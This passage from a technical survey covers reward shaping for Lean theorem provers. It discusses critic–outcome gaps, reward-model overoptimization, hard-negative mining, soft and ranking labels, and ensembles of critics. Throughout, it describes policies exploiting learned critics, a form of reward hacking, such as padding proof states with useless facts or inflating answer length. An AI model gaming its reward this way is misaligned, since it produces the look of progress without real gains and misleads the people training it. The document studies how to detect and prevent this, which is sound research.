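A falling step count does not prove progress, even if the count is accurate, because the steps themselves can change. On 151 theorems that Reaper-1 solved at three points in its training, the average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics before reinforcement learning to 11.2 after the fourth stage and 5.2 after the fifth. The median tactic grew from 19 characters to 23 and then 66, and the median time Lean took to run one rose from 12 milliseconds to 15 and then 43. Multiplying steps by time gives a rough execution time per proof of 260, 170 and 225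 milliseconds, so the fifth stage halved the number of steps but increased the time needed to run them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest counting execution time or the length of the tactics. Reaper-1 also proved more theorems over this period, so the longer tactics were not a sign of failure.

### From a widening gap to falling performance

The best-known measurements of how such a gap grows come from research on training with human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose score they treated as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

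They measured how far a policy had moved by d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's current output probabilities and its original ones. They tested reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The true reward, relative to its starting value, followed

R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon · d)

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL · log d)

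where α sets the early gains and β the rate at which they erode. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Beyond the peak, the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They interpret the difference between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy, much as the critic–outcome gap does for a prover.

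A wider gap doesn't always mean a worse policy, though. Gao and colleagues also work out what happens if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. When the proxy score rises by one unit, the true reward rises on average by

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

With equal variances that is half a unit, so the gap widens while the policy keeps improving. Noise of this kind can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies moving outside the range of the proxy's training data.

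They also varied the amount of training data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the largest KL the policy may reach, they find that the achievable gain scales roughly as √min(log M, K). They prove the upper bound

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

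where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K enters because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective. M enters because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of a limited number of random draws is only so far above average.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A curve in √log M explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, though a curve in log M often fitted almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and did not involve training a policy.

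If the same pattern holds for proofs, the gain from a critic trained on few labels is small and peaks early in optimization. With p = 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the bound by only 27%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM), which rises from about 7 to 11.5 over the same range. The prover should therefore be optimized less against a critic trained on the smaller dataset. Very small datasets may be even worse, since Gao and colleagues' proxies were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

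Neither study used proofs. A proof-progress critic typically learns from search outcomes rather than comparisons between answers, and the prover also learns from verified proofs, which the bound doesn't account for. These results justify caution about a critic trained on little data, but they can't be used to set a numerical limit for a Lean prover.

### When to raise the alarm

A practical alarm combines the gap with a measure of what the prover can do. At each check, the team measures the gap on random states with the frozen reference prover and runs the current prover on held-out theorems with a fixed budget. The alarm goes off if the gap is more than two standard errors wider than at the start for two checks in a row, while verified success on the held-out theorems has not risen. The team can then lower the shaping weight or retrain the critic on the measured outcomes.

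A widening gap alone is weaker evidence of exploitation. If held-out success is still rising, the critic may simply be noisy, or the reference prover may be unable to finish proofs that the current prover can. Retraining the critic may be worthwhile, but there is little reason to stop a run that is producing more proofs.

Proof success can level off for many reasons. Reaper-1's progress began to slow in the third and fourth stages of its reinforcement learning, then resumed after Wang and colleagues switched to small batches of theorems and a larger search budget. The prover was training only on verified proofs, so rewards for failed proofs can't have caused the slowdown. If success levels off while the gap between predicted and realized success stays steady, the training method or the choice of theorems is a more likely cause than the critic.

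Calling the success rate flat also requires a margin of error. On 244 held-out theorems with a success rate near 65%, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a small improvement could go unnoticed. The comparison is more sensitive if every check uses the same theorems and counts how many the prover newly proves and how many it no longer proves.

No one appears to have tested this rule on a Lean prover. It would also need frequent checks, because some policies in the natural-language experiments collapsed within about 30 training steps, and checking only every hundred steps would have caught this too late.

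## Hard negatives mined from failed proof searches

When the gap widens, a team can retrain the critic, but this helps only if the new training data include states that should score low. Some critics have never been trained on such states. LeanProgress was trained only on successful proofs. AlphaProof's value function, which estimates the number of remaining steps, was too, because Hubert and colleagues discarded failed attempts before updating the network.

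Successful proofs alone can't train a critic to predict the chance of success, because every state in them has the label 1 and a critic that outputs 1 everywhere fits the data perfectly. A critic that predicts the number of remaining steps does have to distinguish between states, but it can only extrapolate at dead ends. Suppose a prover has split the goal 2 ≤ 5 badly and now has to prove 100 ≤ 5. This goal looks much like 3 ≤ 5, which Lean closes with one tactic, and a critic trained only on true goals may predict one step for both.

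Failed searches supply the missing examples, but most of them barely change the critic. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the critic's raw output is the score minus the label. A failure, labeled 0, therefore gives a gradient of 0.05 if the critic scores it at 0.05, and one eighteen times as large if the critic scores it at 0.90. The high-scoring failures are the hard negatives, and mining means selecting them. A reward based on the critic's score would also steer the prover toward these states.

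### The mining procedure

1. Run the current prover on the training theorems and collect the states from failed searches.
2. Score the states with the current critic and keep those above a threshold, such as 0.8.
3. Label each state that remains.
4. Mix these states with ordinary failures and with states from verified proofs.
5. Retrain the critic.
6. Test it on fresh failures, from theorems that supplied no training data.

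Including positive states from verified proofs of the same theorems, at similar depths, makes it harder for the critic to learn a shortcut. If the hard negatives average forty hypotheses and the positives average six, the critic can separate them by counting hypotheses, and it will then reject long, correct proofs too. The ratio of failures to successes also affects the critic's scores. If the mixture contains four times as many failures per success as the prover encounters, a state with an even chance of success will score about 0.2. The team can correct this by weighting the examples or by recalibrating the scores on a random sample.

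The final test needs provable states as well as failures, because a critic that halved all its scores would look much better on failures alone.

*Aristotle* (2025), a report by the company Harmonic on its Lean prover, describes training the prover's value function on states from the proofs it found and on nearby states that were "disproven or unproven after significant effort". Nearby states make good negatives because they share most of their context with the positives, which leaves fewer superficial differences for the critic to learn.

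### What a failed search proves

Labelling is the difficult step, because a search can fail in three ways that differ greatly as evidence.

**Disproof.** A state is certainly a dead end if the kernel accepts a proof of its negation, provided the prover negates the right statement. Take a state with a real number x, the hypothesis x > 0 and the goal x > 1. The goal is unprovable, since x could be 1/2. But the prover can't prove the opposite goal, x ≤ 1, from the same hypothesis either, since x could be 2. It must first close the state by moving the variable and the hypothesis into the statement:

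∀ x, (x > 0 → x > 1)

The negation of this closed statement is

∃ x, (x > 0 and x ≤ 1)

and x = 1/2 proves it.

Negating only the goal can also produce wrong labels. In a proof by contradiction, the hypotheses are meant to conflict, and conflicting hypotheses make any goal provable. If a natural number n satisfies both n < 3 and n > 5, for example, the prover can prove both n = 4 and n ≠ 4. The state with the goal n = 4 would then be labeled a dead end because n ≠ 4 has a proof, even though the state is provable. Closing the state before negating it avoids this mistake. The closed statement, that every n with n < 3 and n > 5 equals 4, is true because no such n exists, so its negation has no proof.

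AlphaProof negates a proof state correctly because a special tactic first moves all local hypotheses into the goal. During training, the system chose at random whether each attempt would try to prove or disprove a statement. The network learned from a disproof as it did from any other proof, since the negation of a false statement is true. The training that Hubert and colleagues describe never gives the original false statement a low value. Another team could add a low-value label with almost no extra work, since every disproof identifies a state that is certainly unprovable.

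In *Aristotle*, each state with a single goal has an extra move that leads to the goal's negation, and the search algorithm determines how much effort to spend there. If a state has several independent goals, refuting any one of them shows that the state can't be proved. When goals share a value that the prover hasn't chosen yet, refuting one goal for a particular value is not enough. For example, if the prover must choose m so that 2 ≤ m and m ≤ 5, refuting m ≤ 5 for m = 100 doesn't rule out other choices of m.

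Disproofs are scarce. In *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used about 21,000 CPU days trying to prove or disprove about 82,000 Lean problems, mostly machine-translated from ordinary language. They proved 10,880, disproved 3,195 and left 68,200 undecided, so they disproved only 4.5% of the statements they failed to prove. The share may be higher among states inside a search, where a bad tactic can turn a true goal into a false one.

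Disproofs also miss some of the most likely exploits. Adding a true but useless fact or rewriting an expression back and forth leaves a state as provable as before. The nine facts that Kim and Yun's prover added to the Olympiad problem did not make the problem false, so no disproof could have labelled the resulting state. Disproofs can expose a bad split such as 100 ≤ 5, but a team has to judge such padding by whether it helps the prover finish.

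A search can also stop because Lean rejects every tactic the prover proposes. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) calls such a state invalid and labels it 0. It extends the label to any state whose tactics all lead to invalid states. But Lean places no limit on the number of possible tactics, so the failure shows only that the prover's sample contained nothing useful, not that the state is unprovable. If only one tactic works and the prover proposes it 2% of the time, a sample of 32 tactics will miss it with probability 0.98³² ≈ 52%.

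A search that runs out of time is even weaker evidence, because it leaves promising branches unexplored. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) built a prover for the Metamath proof system that proved 42.9% of their validation theorems within two attempts and 56.5% within 32. It could therefore prove at least 24% of the theorems it failed at first (13.6 of the remaining 57.1 percentage points). AlphaProof solved 33.2% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with two minutes per problem on one Google TPU chip. With extra training on variants of each problem, it solved 58.3%, so at least 38% of the early failures were provable. Both results concern whole theorems, and states deep inside a failed search may be provable less often.

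### When most hard negatives are provable

Mining makes these labelling errors much more common. Suppose 100 of 1,000 failed states are provable, and the critic scores 60% of these and 5% of the 900 dead ends above 0.8. Mining then returns 60 provable states and 45 dead ends. If the team labels them all 0, 57% of the hard negatives are false negatives, compared with 10% in a random sample of the failures.

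In general, if a share π of the failed states is provable, and the critic scores a share a of the provable states and a share b of the dead ends above the threshold, the proportion of false negatives is

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

The table keeps a at 60% and varies the other two numbers.

| Failed states that are provable | Dead ends scored above 0.8 | States mined | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
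| 10% | 1% | 69 | 87% |
| 10% | 5% | 105 | 57% |
| 10% | 50% | 510 | 12% |
| 2% | 5% | 61 | 20% |

The mined labels become less accurate as the critic gets better at recognizing dead ends. With an accurate critic, most high-scoring failures are provable states that the search didn't finish, and labelling them 0 teaches the critic to reject hard but promising positions. The third row is closer to a run in which the prover has already learned to exploit the critic. Most high-scoring failures are then dead ends, so the zero labels are mostly right. Mining with zero labels is therefore safer as a repair after exploitation has begun than as a routine step before training.

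### Searching again before labelling

The team can run a much longer search on 105 mined states than on all 1,000. Suppose the longer search proves 45 of the 60 provable ones. Those 45 become positives, and the remaining 60 states include 15 false negatives, or 25%. To bring the share down to 10%, the search would have to prove 55 of the 60 provable states.

The prover should search for disproofs while it searches for proofs. If it refutes 30 of the 45 dead ends, the team has 30 certain negatives. The team can then leave out the 30 states that remain undecided or give them less weight.

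A fresh search helps even with the original budget, if the critic is supposed to predict success at that budget. The old failure is a biased label because mining selects states that failed. A state with an even chance of success fails half the time, and mining picks it up only in those cases. A new search gives an unbiased label as long as the team keeps the result either way. (As the prover improves, even these labels go out of date.)

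### Soft labels

A team can give an undecided state an intermediate label instead of 0. For example, if half of the 60 states left after the longer search were refuted, 30 undecided states would remain. If 15 of those were provable, a reasonable label would be 0.5.

Lample and colleagues tested soft labels derived from the proof search. Each time the search visits a state, it follows one tactic per goal until it reaches subgoals that are solved, invalid or unexplored. It scores a solved subgoal as 1, an invalid one as 0, and an unexplored one as the critic's own estimate, then multiplies these scores because a proof needs every subgoal. If the search has visited an unsolved state often enough, the state's label is the average product for its best tactic.

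They compared these labels with hard labels, which set every unsolved state to 0, and with a search that had no critic. They ran the tests on Metamath and on Equations, a simple system they built for proving mathematical identities.

| Theorems proved | Soft labels | Hard labels | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 78.1% | 63.1% | 65.6% |
| Metamath, validation | 68.6% | 67.6% | 64.8% |
| Metamath, test | 57.4% | 57.4% | 52.2% |

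On Equations, the prover solved 24 fewer of the 160 test identities with hard labels than with soft labels. It solved four fewer than with no critic, a difference that could be chance. Lample and colleagues conclude that labelling every unsolved state 0 is too pessimistic. On Metamath, hard labels did nearly as well as soft ones and clearly better than no critic. Polu and Sutskever also used hard labels on Metamath, and adding the value function raised their larger prover's success rate from 43.2% to 47.2%. They counted a goal as positive if any search had proved it, which removed some false negatives.

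The difference is probably due to how often the early searches failed on provable theorems. All the Equations identities are true, but the starting prover solved at most 36% of them, even after many attempts, so a large share of the early zeros must have been false negatives. The starting prover for Metamath, by contrast, already proved 61% of the validation theorems in eight attempts.

The soft labels come partly from the critic itself, which matters more when the critic's score is used as a reward than when it only guides search, as it did here. If the critic gives 0.85 to states padded with useless facts, and the search moves only from one padded state to another, the average is also 0.85. Training on that label reinforces the mistake, whereas a hard 0 would have corrected it. A prover trained on the score would have an incentive to find such states. Soft labels based on fresh proof attempts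 avoid this problem because they don't use the critic's estimates.

### Ranking one state above another

A ranking loss requires only a judgement about which of two states is better. With V as the critic's score, the usual form is

loss = −log σ(V(better) − V(worse))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better state's score rises above the other's.

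Wu and colleagues trained their Lean critic on two kinds of pairs. Path pairs take two states from a successful proof and rank the later one higher, so a path with five states gives ten pairs. Sibling pairs compare a state on the successful path with another state that the search reached from the same parent but did not turn into a proof. They rank the state on the path higher, on the grounds that the prover could get from the sibling to that state and finish from there. A Lean tactic can discard information, which may make it impossible to get back, but then the sibling is worse and the ranking still holds.

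Sibling pairs tolerate false negatives better than zero labels do, because a pair with a provable sibling is wrong only if the sibling was the better state, such as when it had a shorter proof that the search missed. If a successful proof contains a detour, path pairs train the critic to score the detour as progress. Wu and colleagues found many irrelevant steps in some of their proofs, and they kept searching for shorter proofs to train on.

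With 256 search passes per theorem, Wu and colleagues' prover solved 59.4% of the MiniF2F test problems when its own probabilities ordered the search, and 65.9%, about 16 more theorems, when the critic guided half the passes. On the problems used in training, critic-guided search also found longer proofs, averaging 4.44 steps against 1.66. The critic helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking loss. Combining two search methods may solve more theorems than using one, and the comparison didn't include a critic trained on binary labels. Wu and colleagues also report that they lacked a stable way to measure a critic's quality, which made the critic hard to improve.

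Ranking has two further drawbacks when the critic's scores are used as a reward. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores are not probabilities, and a team must calibrate them before measuring the critic–outcome gap. Both kinds of pair also require a successful proof, so theorems on which every attempt fails contribute no pairs, even though the shaping reward is meant for those theorems.

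*Compile to Compress* (2026) uses a rule that could address this gap. For a prover that repeatedly revises whole proofs, it ranks the starting point above every revision that is not on a successful path. Applied to proof states, the rule would score a theorem padded with useless facts below the original theorem, as a reward meant to discourage padding should. It would also score real but unfinished progress below the starting point, so false negatives would remain a problem.

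### Treating failures as unlabelled

Another approach treats failed states as a mixture of provable states and dead ends and corrects for the mixture statistically. This is known as learning from positive and unlabelled data. Let L be the average loss from labelling a group of states 0. Then

L(failed) = π · L(provable) + (1 − π) · L(dead ends)

The team can't compute the last term directly because it doesn't know which states are dead ends. But it can estimate L(provable) from states in verified proofs and subtract:

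(1 − π) · L(dead ends) = L(failed) − π · L(provable)

If π = 0.1 and the average loss is 0.30 on the failed states and 1.50 on the provable ones, the right-hand side is 0.15. Half of the apparent loss came from provable states that the critic correctly scored highly.

The correction needs a good estimate of π, which a team could get by running very long searches on a random sample of failures. It also assumes that the provable states among the failures resemble those in verified proofs, but they are probably harder, since the search missed them. In that case, the correction would protect easy states, which don't need it, and the critic would still learn to reject the hard ones. Neither Lample and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tried this method.

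### Training the prover itself on failures

A team could skip the critic and train the prover directly to avoid failed attempts. Zombori and Indruck tried this with plCoP, a prover for first-order logic, in *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025). They raised the probability of one known proof of each theorem and lowered the probability of one failed derivation. The table gives the number of problems solved after five rounds of training when they chose the shortest, the longest or a random example.

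| Example chosen | M2K, proofs only | M2K, with failures | MPTP2078, proofs only | MPTP2078, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1,175 | 1,168 | 547 | 591 |
| Longest | 1,128 | 1,109 | 541 | 545 |
| Random | 1,141 | 1,127 | 550 | 574 |

Negatives from failed searches slightly reduced the number of problems solved on M2K, a set of 2,003, and raised it by up to 8% on MPTP2078. These differences are small compared with how much some of these runs varied from round to round.

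Zombori and Indruck counted a derivation as failed only if it had no legal next step, so timeouts can't explain the losses. They suggest that one failure out of so many possible ones may carry little information, or that they had not balanced the two parts of the loss function properly. A failed derivation can also begin with the same steps as a proof, so lowering the probability of the whole derivation lowers the probability of those good steps too. A critic that labels each state separately avoids this, because it can label a state as promising even if the prover later goes wrong.

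### The cost of a pessimistic critic

A pessimistic critic can make a prover miss proofs it would otherwise find, as happened with VERITAS, the Lean prover by Acharya and colleagues. Its critic shortens the proof search for any theorem it rates below 0.1. Removing the critic let the prover solve five more theorems with GPT-6 Luna and one more with Claude Haiku 5.5, but raised the cost of the search by 26% and 41% respectively. The one-theorem difference is within the variation between runs. The five-theorem difference is probably real, since three runs of the full system with GPT-6 Luna solved 202, 203 and 204 theorems, against 207 without the critic.

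The critic also marked 9 theorems as false with one model and 12 with the other, but the prover later proved one of these 21. A language model's label of "false" therefore cannot replace a disproof checked by the kernel.

The VERITAS critic did not learn from these outcomes, so its mistakes could not accumulate, but they could if a critic were repeatedly trained on mined negatives. A state scored too low gets little search, fails for that reason, and adds another negative label. Using the critic's score as a reward would make this worse, because the prover would learn to avoid such states and the team would collect less evidence about them. Overrated states are easier to detect, since the prover keeps visiting them and failing. A team can guard against persistently low scores by reserving some full-length searches, perhaps a tenth, for states chosen without regard to their score.

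## Ensembles of critics and penalties for uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of critics that score the same proof states, trained so that they don't all make the same mistakes. It is meant to limit the damage from errors nobody has found yet, whereas hard negatives correct errors that a team has already found. If a state padded with useless facts gets a high score from one critic and low scores from the others, the disagreement is a sign that the high score may be wrong.

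### Three ways to combine the scores

The training program needs one number for each state. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for getting it. For k critics with scores c₁, …, c_k, the rules are

mean: m = (1/k) Σ cᵢ

minimum: min(c₁, …, c_k)

variance penalty: m − κ · (1/k) Σ (cᵢ − m)²

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The result replaces the single critic's score, and the program still multiplies it by the shaping weight λ. The minimum here runs over critics, whereas min-form credit takes the minimum over the steps of a solution.

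Suppose three critics score two states. The numbers are invented.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' scores | 0.90, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.65, 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.700 | 0.617 |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Variance | 0.0800 | 0.0006 |
| Variance penalty, κ = 1 | 0.620 | 0.616 |
| Variance penalty, κ = 2 | 0.540 | 0.616 |

A ranks higher by the mean, and B ranks higher by the minimum. With the variance penalty, B ranks higher at κ = 2, but A is still narrowly ahead at κ = 1. The ranking switches at about κ = 1.05. Many programs calculate variance by dividing by k − 1 instead of k, which raises A's variance to 0.12 and puts B ahead at κ = 1 too. A team also can't copy a value of κ from work on human preferences, because the reward models there produce scores on an unbounded scale rather than probabilities.

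Averaging the critics' scores does not stop a policy from exploiting one faulty critic, as Coste and colleagues note. If the scores are probabilities, the damage is limited, because one critic out of five can raise the mean by at most 0.2. Taking the minimum is safe as long as at least one critic doesn't overrate the state, but it is pessimistic. If the critics are right on average and have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest of three scores averages 0.085 below the truth and the lowest of five averages 0.116 below.

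An exploit can still increase the reward despite the variance penalty. Suppose all three critics score a state at 0.30, and the prover raises one of the scores to 0.90. The mean rises to 0.50 and the variance to 0.08, so with κ = 2 the reward rises from 0.30 to 0.50 − 2 × 0.08 = 0.34. In general, raising one of k equal scores by d increases the reward unless κ is at least k/((k − 1)d), which is 2.5 in this case.

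### Missing data and bad luck

The outcome of a proof search can be uncertain for two reasons. The critics may have been trained on too few similar states to estimate the chance of success, which is called epistemic uncertainty. The prover also samples its tactics at random, which creates aleatoric uncertainty that remains even if every critic estimates the chance of success exactly. For example, if half of all searches from a state succeed, the correct score is 0.50, and the critics can all agree on that score while the outcome of any one search is still uncertain.

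For an outcome that is either success or failure, the two parts add up exactly:

m(1 − m) = (1/k) Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) + (1/k) Σ (cᵢ − m)²

The left side is the total variance of the outcome, the first term on the right is the part due to luck, and the last term is the disagreement. For state A this gives 0.21 = 0.13 + 0.08. For a state that all three critics score at 0.50, it gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.

The penalty should include only the disagreement among the critics, because the mean already accounts for the chance of failure. Subtracting the total variance with κ = 1 would turn a score of m into m − m(1 − m) = m². The score would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 for a state with a 50% chance of success, and from 0.1 to 0.01 for one with a 10% chance. This would proportionally reduce scores most for the hard theorems that the shaping reward is supposed to help with.

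Disagreement among critics is an imperfect measure of missing data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the spread of predictions from an ensemble trained once on a fixed dataset can simply reflect random initialization. In the case it analyses, doubling one training setting quadruples the variance with no change in the data. A team should therefore check, on states with verified outcomes, whether its critics are wrong more often where they disagree.

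Critics trained by ranking pairs of states need another precaution, because adding a constant to all of a critic's scores doesn't change its loss. If two critics differ only in that one scores every state 2 points higher, the variance is 1 on every state even though they rank the states identically. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in reward models, adds a term to the loss to prevent such offsets.

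### A dead end that every critic overrates

Suppose the three critics score a third state, C, at 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91, but C is a dead end. Its mean is 0.897, its minimum is 0.88, and its variance is 0.0002. All three rules rank C above both A and B. Because C's variance is even lower than B's, raising κ only increases C's lead.

Critics trained on the same searches could easily share an error. If one critic learned from those searches to reward long lists of hypotheses, the others probably did too. Padding a state with hypotheses would then raise all the scores together, and no way of combining them would correct the error.

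### How ensembles performed against human-preference reward models

The two best-known tests of reward-model ensembles date from 2023 and used models that are small by current standards. Both involved training on preferences between answers, not proofs.

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' setup, with a "gold" reward model as the judge. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, and used them to optimize a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

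In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. Using the minimum or the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, but ensembles of three did worse.

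They also found that, with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty (κ = 0.1). Without the penalty, training evidently moved the policy toward answers on which the models disagreed. A team training a prover on the critics' mean score could watch for the same growth in variance, which takes almost no extra computation to measure once the critics have scored the states.

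Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using real preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best.

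This design let them compare ensembles whose members had separate pretraining with ensembles whose members shared it. With best-of-n sampling and the mean rule, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy at these rates:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five members, shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, separate pretraining | 90.0% |

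The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum did worst overall. In reinforcement learning, policies still overoptimized many of the ensembles whose members shared pretraining, but they overoptimized ensembles of separately pretrained members only when those members were the smallest models.

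Some exploits persisted even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists. Lists made up only about 8% of the training answers, and were equally common among the answers people preferred and those they rejected. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post, whereas those rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The ensemble failed to prevent these changes because its members gave higher scores to the same features.

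Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push a policy into such regions, where all members extrapolate in the same wrong way. State C would be an example in theorem proving.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the first, one gold model generated all the labels and judged the final results, and the added noise was random, which averaging removes. Human labelers can consistently prefer superficial features, and every ensemble member learns that preference. Lean's kernel is closer to the gold model when a search succeeds, but labels from failed searches can also be consistently wrong, for example by marking every long proof as a failure.

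### When averaging provably works

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that averaging more reward models helps, under a strong assumption about their errors. Let r* be the true reward and r₁, …, r_n the members of the ensemble. The theorem assumes that all the rewards are bounded, that the members are independent draws from one distribution (such as separate training runs), and that for every output

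E[rᵢ] = r*

so the members are correct on average everywhere. Take the policy that best balances the averaged reward against distance from its starting point. Its expected true reward then approaches what the same optimization would achieve with r* itself, and the shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues first prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error of the averaged reward, measured on outputs of the starting policy. They then show that this error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of ensemble members, because independent errors with an average of zero partly cancel.

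Training with different seeds can make the members independent without making them correct on average. If the shared data reward padding, then so does the average of infinitely many training runs. Suppose each critic overrates a certain kind of state by 0.20 and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.20. The root-mean-square error of the average is

√(0.20² + 0.20²/n)

which is 0.28 for one critic, 0.22 for five and 0.205 for twenty. It can never fall below 0.20. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

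The theorem also applies only to the mean, and only to a policy that solves the optimization problem exactly. In the paper's experiments, GRPO and PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well short of that optimum.

### Making critics differ usefully

An ensemble therefore helps only to the extent that its members make different errors. Suppose each of three critics overrates 10% of dead ends. If their errors were independent, all three would overrate the same dead end only 0.1% of the time. If all three overrated the same 6% of dead ends, the ensemble would miss at least those. A team can measure the overlap by searching from a random sample of states and counting how often every critic gave a high score to a state where the search failed.

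Separate pretraining has the best evidence, which comes from Eisenstein and colleagues. Most teams can't afford to pretrain five models, but they can build critics on existing language models from different developers. These models were probably trained on much of the same text, so their errors will still overlap somewhat.

A design that needs less compute puts several small scoring networks, called heads, on top of one language model. Qiao and colleagues keep the heads different by adding the output of a fixed, randomly initialized network to each one. They then combine the scores with weights that favour heads that matched past outcomes well and heads that give low scores. The factor that favours low scores is proportional to exp(−cᵢ/β), where cᵢ is the score from head i. A small β puts most of the weight on the lowest score, so the rule lies between taking the mean and taking the minimum.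 With β = 0.5 and equally reliable heads, state A would score 0.53 and state B 0.62.

In tests on problems with images, this design reduced the average Brier score from 0.209 for an ordinary scorer to 0.173. Using it to choose the best of 16 solutions gave an average accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary scorer. The tests didn't include training a policy against the scores. All the heads read the same internal representation of a solution, so none of them can distinguish padding from progress if that representation doesn't.

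Critics can also differ in what they predict. The two process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested had different targets, and policies exploited them in different ways. In an ensemble, one critic could estimate the chance of completing the proof while another, like the critic built by George and colleagues, predicts the number of remaining steps. Before comparing the two, the team should convert the step counts to probabilities with the same table it uses for the critic–outcome gap.

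The third option is to vary the failures in the training data. One critic could learn from states that the kernel has shown to be false, another from searches that ran out of time, and another from the failures of an earlier prover. Coste and colleagues gave every ensemble member all the data because members trained on less had higher validation loss. To avoid splitting the whole dataset, the critics can share the verified proofs and differ only in their negative examples. Nobody appears to have tested such an ensemble on Lean states.

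Sampling one model repeatedly is no substitute for using different models. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), which selects training questions for reasoning models, points out that a model can answer a question consistently because the question is easy or because it matches the model's biases. The paper therefore measures disagreement among three solvers that differ in architecture or sampling temperature.

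### A single model that estimates its own uncertainty

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, avoid the ensemble by training one reward model to output a distribution. For each answer it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then

∫ sigmoid(z) · N(z | μ₁ − μ₂, √(σ₁² + σ₂²)) dz

where N is the normal density. If the model ranks a pair correctly, a narrower distribution makes the observed preference more probable, so training reduces σ. If it ranks the pair wrongly, training increases σ. The uncertainty of an answer is the average overlap between its distribution and those of other recent answers, and the reward is μ minus a multiple of that uncertainty.

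Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant with this reward and with several alternatives. Another language model then judged its answers against those of GPT-4o.

| Reward | Training steps before the peak | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Variance penalty, five models | 896 | 47.8% |
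| Probabilistic model | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but barely changed the best result, which fits the mixed results from 2023. The probabilistic model has a larger advantage in win rate than in steps. All the step counts are multiples of 64, so its 64-step lead over the ensembles may be a difference of only one checkpoint.

The method would need changes before it could score proof states, because its measure of uncertainty includes label noise by design. As Sun and colleagues reversed more of the training preferences, the uncertainty rose until half were reversed, then fell. For a proof-progress critic, luck in the search adds noise to the labels, so the method would penalize states with a middling chance of success even if the critic's estimate of that chance were exact.

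A critic that predicts a distribution for the chance of success can't learn the distribution's width directly from a single success-or-failure label per state, because the probability of that label depends only on the distribution's mean. Several searches from the same state would provide information about the width. Even then, predicting a distribution doesn't guarantee better estimates. Qiao and colleagues tested BetaPRM, a scorer that predicts such a distribution, and its average Brier score was 0.225, worse than the ordinary scorer's 0.209.

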